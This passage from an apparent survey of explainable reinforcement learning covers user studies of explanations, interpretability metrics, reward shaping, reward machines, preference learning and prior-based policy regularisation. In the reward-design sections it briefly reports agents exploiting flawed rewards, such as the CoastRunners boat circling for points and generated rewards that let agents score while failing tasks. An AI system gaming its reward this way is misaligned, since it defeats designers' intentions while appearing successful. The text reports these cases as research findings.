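Gyevnar and Towers call on researchers to judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them, with ratings of satisfaction or confidence only as a supplement. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to check how well people do without one. Response time is easy to record but very noisy, since a quick answer may come from a clear explanation or a careless reader.

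### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Questionnaires are easy to run, and explanations often get high ratings on them. For example, participants rated CausalXRL's graphs for single moments 4.75 out of 5 for reliability, but this rating doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong graph.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared participants' ratings with their performance, though its simulated AI gave advice about food rather than controlling an agent. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients. The AI's advice came with either photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with photos and 48% with ingredient lists. Yet 65% of them trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more, and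 63% preferred it.

A separate group only had to predict what the AI would decide. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time 62% preferred the photos. A prediction test would have missed the difference that mattered. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can skip it and accept the AI's advice when making their own.

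Ratings were also misleading in a driving study. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) gave each of 231 people one explanation of the same motorway driving policy: a decision tree, a program or one of two written descriptions. Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. With the explanation, people given the tree got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people given the written descriptions. However, participants rated the clearer of the two descriptions as more useful than the tree. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

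Participants who had first seen a video of the car crashing had a less favourable attitude to the explanation than those who had seen the car finish safely, but they used the explanation just as well. Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of language models, found that explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

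### Two experiments with strategy games

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four map areas each turn. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the decomposed action values, and a fourth saw both. On each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

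People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw only the game. However, a quarter of the basic marks for a description were for saying that the agent aimed to maximise its score, and the reward bars came close to revealing this. The bars also helped some people find a fault. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random to explore, and its action values still included the penalty for such attacks after exploration had stopped. Only eight participants noticed that the agent expected penalties it would not receive, and all eight had seen the bars.

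Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy varied widely from turn to turn, and no group got better with practice. On three turns, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some who saw both tried to take everything into account, while those with no explanation applied a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to be right. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

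In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) found a clearer benefit. They showed 120 people clips of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II with four possible actions. Participants could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action, and received an explanation based on a causal graph, a list of relevant variables, or no explanation. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. Those given the simpler of two causal explanations got about 5.5 right on average, compared with 4.2 for those given no explanation. The more detailed one gave a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant.

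The people who predicted best did not rate their understanding of the agent or their trust in it significantly higher. Researchers who rely on ratings can therefore miss a real improvement, as well as see one that isn't there.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a game state with an explanation and asked them which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

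| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the video and the next-action description about equally well, although their accuracy differed by 24 points. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Greydanus and colleagues had reported that their maps helped non-experts reason better about Atari agents, but a person can know which objects affect an action without knowing the agent's goal. Much of the reward forecast's success came from one easy clue, since only the agent trained to lose lives predicted negative rewards. On the other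 three goals, people's accuracy with the forecast averaged about 30%.

The video may have helped only because people saw the agent play for a few seconds. To test this, the researchers would need another group that watched an ordinary clip of the agent. The study's closest thing to a baseline is the next-action description, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such descriptions as baselines. The saliency maps did not help people more than this description did.

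Explanations may also have to work while a person is busy. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play the cooking game Overcooked with a learned agent as their partner. One part of the agent's policy chooses a sub-task, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. At key moments, some players saw the agent's current sub-task as text, others heard it spoken, and the rest received no explanation.

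Players with explanations averaged 114 points and those without averaged 125, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores rose faster among players with explanations, but this was not significant either, and their lower average suggests they started further behind. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it does not show that explanations are useless in such games. Most of the players were also experienced gamers, and in an earlier Minecraft experiment by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, explanations made experts do worse, while novices did better when they were told the agent's current task.

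The clearest effect was that spoken explanations weakened players' bond with the agent. Players who heard them rated the bond at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who saw text and 4.7 for those who got no explanation. The messages correctly described the policy's current choice, but the policy chose again at every time step and often chose differently. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech led players to expect a partner that would do what it had announced. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, which may have kept them from being disappointed.

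Explanations helped people more when they were designed for the question people had to answer. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw maps of a search-and-rescue mission and answered questions about which tasks the agents would do and when. One type of explanation separated conditions that always applied from those that only sometimes did. Participants did better with it than with an existing type that covered one agent at a time.

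### Scoring policies without people

User studies are expensive, and each can cover only a few policies. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues tried to use automated measurements to estimate simulatability, the ease of working out a policy's action by hand. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, about 35,000 of them for basic control tasks. The copies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that split on weighted sums, and small neural networks.

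They measured how long each copy took to choose an action and how many bytes its code occupied. The first number stands for the work of calculating one action, and the second for the work of reading the whole policy. Measured directly, these numbers mean little, because software libraries perform many multiplications in one fast operation and hide them behind a single line of code. The researchers therefore "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python with each calculation written out in sequence. An unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car, with names added and numbers rounded, is:

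```
left  =  0.97*position - 30.83*velocity + 0.58
coast = -0.21*position + 22.59*velocity - 0.63
right = -0.76*position +  8.24*velocity + 0.05
# take the action with the highest score
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.52, −0.07 and 0.59, so the car pushes right. At velocity −0.02 they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left.

Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same scores whatever their size, but after unfolding, larger policies scored worse, as expected. Trees chose actions faster than neural networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree. Measured by size, however, a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

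Kohler and colleagues found that a more readable policy doesn't necessarily earn less reward, though researchers often assume it does. In a lunar-landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best compromise between simplicity and reward. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the most complex copies did not reach the target score. None of the copies reached the target in Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

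No type of policy did best on every task, probably because the tasks need different calculations. A lander has to balance several speeds and angles at once, which suits weighted sums, while Pong may need only a few comparisons of position. The method of copying could also explain some of the differences, because the researchers fitted the networks with standard settings and those that failed in Pong may have been poorly trained. The researchers also set the targets partly by judgement. For a hopping robot, they lowered the usual target from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the available expert networks earned only 2,200.

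Simplicity still reduces performance on some tasks. The average copy performed worse than its teacher on the simulated robots and Atari games, whereas Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots lost little or no performance. Developers need to measure the loss for their own task.

### What running time leaves out

Kohler and colleagues compared their measurements with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations, and with the time a program needs to prove facts about small networks, but did not test the measurements on people themselves. Proofs took much longer for networks that scored worse on either measure. This supports using the measurements to estimate how hard a policy is to verify, but the operations that slow down verification software differ from those that slow down human readers. A processor multiplies 30.83 by 0.02 almost as quickly as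 it compares two numbers, whereas most people need far longer for the multiplication.

Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment shows how much the format matters. Their tree, program and written descriptions all expressed one policy, so unfolding would turn them into essentially the same Python code with the same running time. But people predicted the car's actions much better with the tree than with the written descriptions, and they rated the program as harder to use than any other format. Only 46 of the 231 participants had any experience of computer science. The best format also depends on the reader, since those with little experience got relatively more help from the clearer written description.

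The size measure can even penalise clarity. Replacing `velocity` with `v` in the Mountain Car policy would make the file smaller and the code harder to understand, with no real change in running time. The unnamed inputs in Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree similarly make it harder to understand.

Running time also can't show whether a reader understands the idea behind a calculation. Near the bottom of the valley, the three Mountain Car formulas roughly amount to pushing in the direction the car is already moving. Someone who notices this can usually predict the action without arithmetic, and can see that the car is building speed to climb the hill.

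To test the proxy directly, researchers could give people policies that differ in running time and size, then check whether people take longer and make more mistakes with the policies that score worse. Until then, running time is most useful for comparing similar policies, such as two trees with the same named inputs, where a faster decision usually means the reader has fewer questions to follow.

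## Putting human knowledge into the reward

An explanation can reveal a fault in a policy, but someone still has to correct it, usually by changing the reward and training again. Designers typically write a reward as a weighted sum of terms, such as progress along the road, comfort and a penalty for crashing. Like the robot's water penalty, a weight sets how much one term counts relative to the others, but it does not set how often the car will crash.

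Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 1,000 for a crash. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres breaks even, so one that crashes slightly less often earns more by driving than by staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. For nine of them, it could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car a higher total. By the paper's rough estimate, even the strictest would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

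With a realistic penalty, an untrained policy crashes so often that it may learn to stand still and never get the experience it needs. Designers therefore add hints about how to drive. Of the 19 papers in the survey, 13 rewarded behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These hints can conflict with good driving, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

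### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Shaping can backfire if the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose the designer of the robot on the six-tile floor adds a reward of 0.5 for every move that brings the robot closer to the charger, and nothing for moves away. With γ = 0.9 and a water penalty of 0.1, the wet route now returns 1.75 and the dry route 1.95. But moving back and forth forever between the last two tiles of the top row returns 2.58, so the best policy never reaches the charger.

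OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same fault in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

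Potential-based shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

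because each step subtracts what the previous one added. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. Either way, every policy gains the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking doesn't change.

If the robot's potential is −0.1 for each move still needed to reach the charger, it starts at −0.2. The two moves of the wet route earn an extra 0.11 and 0.1, which total 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.2 after discounting. The four moves of the dry route earn an extra −0.07, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.1, which also total 0.2 after discounting. The returns rise to 1.0 for the wet route and 0.929 for the dry route, so the gap is still 0.071. Shuttling forever also adds 0.2, so it is no longer attractive.

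Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The guarantee doesn't extend to faster learning, however. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed varies with the choice of potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains that, for a table of action values, shaping is equivalent to starting each entry at the state's potential. The effect of shaping is less predictable with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning, although in theory it should make no difference.

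The guarantee also limits what a designer can express. A potential can encode the charger's location, but it can't make the robot stay dry if the wet route earns more reward. Knowledge about what people want has to go into the reward itself.

### Reward machines

Some instructions depend on what has already happened. If a robot must fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office without ever touching a vase, arriving at the office deserves a reward only if the robot has the coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write such tasks as a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur. For this task, the machine is:

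| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Touches vase | Failed | 0 |
| No coffee | Reaches coffee, vase untouched | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Touches vase | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches office, vase untouched | Done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. "Failed" and "Done" end the episode. The policy receives the machine's state along with the robot's position, so the robot can act differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has the coffee.

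Because the learning algorithm has access to the reward machine, it can learn more from each step. If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary algorithm learns only that this earned nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also works out what the same move would have earned in the "has coffee" state, and adds that experience to the training data. When the robot first finds the coffee, it has therefore already learned something about how to reach the office.

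The test used a simulated half-cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points and was rewarded for each complete lap. A standard algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps. With the extra experiences, the cheetah averaged about nine laps per episode. A second method, which learned a separate sub-policy for each change of machine state, averaged about six because it reached each point at full speed and overshot. The sub-policies did best on a straight run with checkpoints, where the cheetah didn't need to slow down.

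A person can read from the table exactly what the designer asked for, including the ban on touching the vase. But the reward doesn't make that ban absolute. Suppose a ten-step route is safe and a six-step route has a 10% chance of hitting the vase. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 for the safe route and 0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0.53 for the risky one, so the best policy takes the risky route. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, which would again need a weight, or set a separate limit on how often the agent may break it.

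### Temporal logic and unreliable labels

Designers can also state such tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. The coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬vase

where F means "at some point from now on" and G means "always". In words, the robot must at some point get the coffee and later reach the office, and it must never touch the vase. Software can translate many formulas of this kind into reward machines. The formula forbids touching the vase even after the delivery, whereas the machine above stops checking once the task is done. The objective matters too. A policy trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, with no discount for time, would choose the safe ten-step route.

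Reward machines can describe loops, alternatives and tasks the agent can do in any order, but they have a fixed number of states and so can't count without limit. A more practical problem is that something has to detect the events. A simulator can report that the robot has touched the vase, but a real robot has to infer this from cameras and other sensors. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) gives the example of a car that must determine from a partly blocked view whether a pedestrian is crossing.

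False detections are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose the robot picks up coffee in 1% of steps, and its detector responds to 95% of real pickups but also to 2% of other steps. The probability that a detection is real is then 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or about 32%, so a machine that accepts every detection would usually send the robot to the office without coffee. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a similar mistake in a mining task, where an agent mistakes another mineral for gold, goes to the depot too early and fails. A better policy might dig in several places first.

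*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of assuming that the labels are right. The method also learns the machine from records of noisy events. Agents trained this way did about as well as those with hand-written machines, and better than those that used a recurrent network to remember the past. But a learned machine reflects what the algorithm inferred about the task, so someone still has to check that it matches what people wanted.

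### Policies with adjustable weights

The methods so far fix the balance between goals before training. If users need to change it later, developers can keep the reward terms separate. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) does this by making the reward a vector with one component per objective. Developers can then train a single policy that takes a weight for each objective as extra input. Each training episode uses a different set of weights, both to calculate the reward and as input to the policy. A user can then increase the weight on comfort, for instance, without retraining the policy.

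In theory, the direction of the effect is predictable. Let J be the expected total of one reward term and K the weighted total of all the others. Suppose one policy is best when the term has weight w, and another, with totals J′ and K′, is best at a higher weight w′. Then

wJ + K ≥ wJ′ + K′ and w′J′ + K′ ≥ w′J + K

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(J′ − J) ≥ 0, so J′ is at least as large as J. Raising the weight on comfort therefore can't make the ride less comfortable by the designer's measure, though it may raise or lower the other terms. This result holds only for policies that are the best possible at each setting, and a trained network may fall short of that, particularly at weights or in situations that were rare in training.

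The size of the effect is harder to predict. On the six-tile floor, raising the water penalty, w, changes nothing until it passes 0.171, when the robot switches from the wet route to the dry one. Adjusting the penalty also can't produce some compromises. Suppose a third route took three moves and got the robot half as wet. Its return would be 0.81 − 0.5w, compared with 0.9 − w for the wet route and 0.729 for the dry one. It would beat the wet route only if w were above 0.18 and the dry route only if w were below 0.162, so the robot would never choose it.

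The effects of adjustable reward weights are easiest to predict when behaviour changes gradually with the weights, the policy is close to optimal at every setting, and the user stays within the range used in training. Developers can check this by running the policy at many settings in a simulator and recording the total for each reward term. Successor features, which Bahrpeyma describes as a related approach, store the expected discounted total of each feature under a known policy. That policy's action values for new weights are then a weighted sum of these totals, provided the reward is linear in the features and the environment stays the same.

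### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over much of the trial and error in reward design. In the Eureka method, the model reads a description of the task and the environment's code, then writes several reward functions in Python. The system trains a policy with each, keeps the best reward, and shows the model how the values of that reward's terms changed during training to help it write a better version. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports one round in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The eight rewards produced policies with success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

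The paper compares six methods of this kind and tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Each further round of revision tended to help less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later versions mainly adjusted the weights. In tests on 20 tasks for a robot hand, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4% let the agent score highly while failing the task. For URDP, another method, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%.

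Good benchmark scores can also hide bad behaviour. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which showed that the benchmark's reward was itself faulty. In a simulated care task, a policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

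Video is a poor way to catch such faults because it doesn't show force. The raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks. The code of a generated reward is more useful because its terms usually have names such as "reach" and "press". A reader who thinks to check can see whether any term penalises force, though not whether the penalty is large enough.

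### Rewards learned from comparisons

People who can't put a number on comfort or safety can often say which of two movements they prefer. A common way to learn a reward from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the total reward of each movement. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take path A, which keeps 0.3 metres further from a laptop, or path B, which keeps 0.2 metres further from a person. With weights of 5 for the laptop and 2 for the person, A's reward is higher by 1.1 and the model gives it a 75% chance of being chosen. With the weights swapped, the chance is 40%. If the person chooses A, the first set of weights becomes nearly twice as likely relative to the second.

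In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use comparisons to fill gaps left by demonstrations. A person concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. Their earlier work, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detects ambiguous features like this by how much they vary between demonstrations. The new method discards what the robot had inferred about these features and asks the person to compare movements that differ in them. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

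In simulation, the robot's chosen movements earned an average of 13% more reward after five questions with the new starting point than with standard preference learning. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, although the researchers told the robot which feature was uncertain instead of having it infer this. In simulations with a single uncertain feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because questions focused on that feature stopped showing how to balance it against the others.

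The result is still a short list of weights on named features, which anyone can inspect, whereas a neural network trained on comparisons of raw video has no such list. People can test either kind of reward on pairs of behaviours they are sure how to rank, such as the parked car and the crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this into a measure of agreement between a reward function and a person's preferences, but warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

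### Reading the reward is not reading the policy

In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tests, an agent had to touch a red ball, then a green one, then a blue one, without touching any other colour in between. The reward machine for this task fits in a small diagram, but the policy was a network with three layers of 1,024 units and more than two million weights. The machine's current state shows which ball the agent should touch next, but not how the agent will reach it or whether it will avoid the others.

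People can use a readable reward to decide what to test. CoinRun's reward was correct and simple enough to state in one sentence, but researchers had to move the coin to discover that the agent was ignoring it.

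## Penalising departures from a prescribed behaviour

Reward machines and learned rewards describe what should happen in the world. Designers can also describe how the policy should act, and penalise it during training for acting differently. For example, a delivery company might want its vans to favour right turns, or a carmaker might want simulated drivers to behave like people. This method, called policy regularisation, adds a term to the training objective that depends on the policy's actions and not on the task reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is best, and designers use it to do so.

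### The penalty and its weight

The general objective is

J(π) = expected return − α D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the prior policy, D measures how far the learned policy is from it, and α is the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

This is zero if both policies give every action the same probability, and positive otherwise.

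For a single decision, the best policy has a simple formula. If action a has the value Q(a), the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Raising π(a) slightly changes this total at the rate Q(a) − α log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − α. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving a little probability from one action to another would increase the total. So log(π(a)/π₀(a)) equals Q(a)/α plus a constant, and

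π(a) = π₀(a) e^(Q(a)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 1, the formula multiplies 0.2 by e, or 2.72, and leaves 0.8 unchanged. The first action gets 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.8), or about 0.40. With α = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or 148, and the first action gets about 0.97. Multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as cutting α from 1 to 0.2, so α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. In a longer task, the formula still holds in each state, but Q includes future penalties, which depend on what the policy does later.

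If the prior gives each of M actions the same probability, 1/M, the divergence becomes

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + log M = log M − H(π)

where H is the entropy of the policy. Since log M is constant, penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. Entropy regularisation, which algorithms such as soft actor-critic use to keep an agent exploring, is therefore a pull towards acting at random. In the example, a uniform prior would give the first action a probability of 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 0.2.

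### The same prior in every state

Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, use a prior that is just a list of action probabilities, the same in every state. They call the approach affinity-based learning. Its penalty is a squared error instead of a KL divergence:

L = (1/M) Σ (π(aⱼ) − π₀(aⱼ))²

with a weight λ in place of α. They tested it on a grid of six by six squares, where an agent had to reach a randomly placed destination by turning left, going straight or turning right. The prior was (0, 0.6, 0.4) for these three actions, and λ was 2. When the destination was to the left, the agent reached it by a series of right turns. When it was straight ahead, the agent made no turns at all. In a second test, two agents with mirror-image priors shared the grid, and each kept to its own preferred turn. The published evidence is a handful of example routes, with no count of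 how often the agents broke the rule.

The choice of penalty matters most where the prior gives an action zero probability. The table compares two policies under such a prior. It lists the KL divergence twice, once for each order of the two policies in the formula, because the order changes the result.

| Policy (left, straight, right) | Squared error, times 2 | KL, policy first | KL, prior first |
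|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| (0.1, 0.54, 0.36) | 0.01 | infinite | 0.11 |

The first policy never turns left but goes straight too often. The second turns left a tenth of the time, although the prescribed behaviour never turns left. If the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the second policy's penalty is infinite, and no reward can make up for it. Under the squared error, the second policy's penalty is less than a tenth of the first's.

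In a one-step problem, the best policy under the squared error adds to the prior instead of multiplying it:

π(a) = π₀(a) + (M/2λ)(Q(a) − average Q)

as long as every result lies between 0 and 1. If turning left is worth 0.1 more than the other two actions, the best policy turns left 5% of the time. If it is worth 1 more, the figure is 50%. A designer who needs a firm ban on left turns therefore can't get it from this penalty, although it was enough in the routes that Maree and Omlin show.

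The training algorithm also compares the prior with the policy's average output over a batch of 256 steps. An agent could deterministically go straight in 60% of those steps and turn right in the other 40% without being penalised. This suits navigation, where a van shouldn't turn at random, but it means that the prior doesn't indicate where the van will turn.

### Investing by personality

In *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management*, Maree and Omlin (2022) applied the method to personal finance. They trained five agents to invest 10,000 Norwegian kroner a month for 30 years, dividing the money among stocks, property, savings, extra mortgage payments and luxury goods. Each agent represented one personality trait, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. To produce the priors, the researchers ranked the assets by properties such as risk and novelty,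 with help from experts at a bank, and matched these properties to the traits. Another agent mixed the five strategies to suit a customer's personality, which a separate network estimated from spending records.

The priors describe the five agents only loosely. Scaling the published coefficients as the paper describes gives the extraversion agent a prior of 57% for stocks, but the trained agent put all its money into stocks every month. The conscientiousness agent's prior is 44% for the mortgage, 30% for property and 23% for savings, but the trained agent bought only property at first and later switched to paying off the mortgage. The prior does not indicate this order, which matters a great deal to an investor.

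The researchers trained mixtures for four customers, whose portfolios ended at 20.9 to 23.8 million kroner. Buying only stocks would have produced 27.7 million. An index measured how well the holdings matched each customer's personality. The mixtures scored 2% to 7% higher on it than a simple weighted average of the five strategies for three customers, and 34% higher for the fourth. But the mixing agent was trained to maximise this index, and no customer rated the advice. *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Maree, 2023) reports that a major Norwegian bank was interested in offering the system as a product.

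The agents gave all four customers broadly the same advice, which was to pay down the mortgage, then buy stocks, then move into savings towards retirement. This is conventional wisdom, although the objective did not include risk. Maree and Omlin could not tell whether the agents had learned something deep about investing or had merely balanced profit against the prior.

In a second paper, *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*, Maree and Omlin (2022) acknowledge that the priors left such "why" questions unanswered, and they fit a surrogate to each of the five agents. Each surrogate is a Markov model, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next and for the investment made in each. They sort two market indicators and the age of the portfolio into 168 possible states, of which 102 occurred. Given only the first state, the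 models closely reproduced the agents' investments in plots, but Maree and Omlin report no fidelity figure.

The age of the portfolio mattered far more than the market indicators. Maree and Omlin take this as a reason to trust the agents in unfamiliar markets. However, the agents learned from a single price history that began in 1994, so the age of the portfolio also identified the calendar year. An agent that had memorised which years were good for stocks would produce the same result, and only a test on other price histories could show whether the agents had done this.

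### Agents meant to show virtues

Virtue ethics emphasises a person's character, meaning stable tendencies such as honesty or courage, more than rules or consequences. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) proposed using priors to give agents such tendencies. Their main example is *Papers, Please*, a video game about an immigration officer who can take bribes to support a family. The prior might favour honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. They also suggested letting the prior depend on the state, so that the officer might act differently when a relative is dying.

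A later experiment used a simplified version of the game. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) report in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that the agent chose the virtuous action more often as the weight increased, and that at high weights the frequency of this action approached its frequency in the prior. They object that the setting had only one agent and a fixed chance of arrest, that the results were sensitive to the combination of weight and prior, and that the study did not report how much of one value the agent gave up for another. They still recommend the method as one of four components of a virtuous agent, and suggest varying the weight during training and applying the penalty to only some actions.

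Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, address the first objection with a two-player game based on a board game about a couple. On each of 100 turns, both agents choose one of three randomly generated options, which raise or lower traits such as discipline and gentleness. Each agent has its own trait goals and also needs 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship, which depends partly on both agents choosing the same option. Vishwanath and Omlin tried both fixed and state-dependent priors. If an option would move the agent towards an unmet goal for its favoured trait, the state-dependent prior gives that option a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

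| Prior for both agents | All goals reached | Favoured goal reached | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – | 29.7 |
| Equal probabilities | 57% | – | 34.8 |
| Option 1 | 68% | – | 15.1 |
| Discipline | 58% | 99% | 35.4 |
| Gentleness | 63% | 98% | 31.5 |
| Satisfaction | 65% | 95% | −8.0 |

Agents without a prior reached their goals for any given trait about half the time and the satisfaction goal 8% of the time, so the state-dependent priors clearly had the intended effect on the favoured goal. But the share of all goals reached is a poor measure of virtue. The contents of option 1 are random, so a preference for it expresses no virtue. Yet that preference produced the highest share in the table, because agents that choose the same option tend to gain satisfaction. A uniform prior did almost as well as one for discipline.

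The satisfaction prior also needed a weight of 1,000, compared with 5 for the other traits, which supports Ghasemi and Crowley's point about sensitivity. At that weight, the agents gave up so much reward that their average score was negative. A designer couldn't have predicted the weight or the score from the prior.

### Whether the prior makes the policy interpretable

Maree describes agents trained in this way as inherently interpretable, and Vishwanath and Omlin describe theirs as interpretable at a human level. Whether they are interpretable depends on the definition. Maree defines interpretability as the tools people need to reason about a model's behaviour, and a prior is such a tool. A customer can learn from the prior that an agent tends to avoid stocks, which they would not learn from the network's weights.

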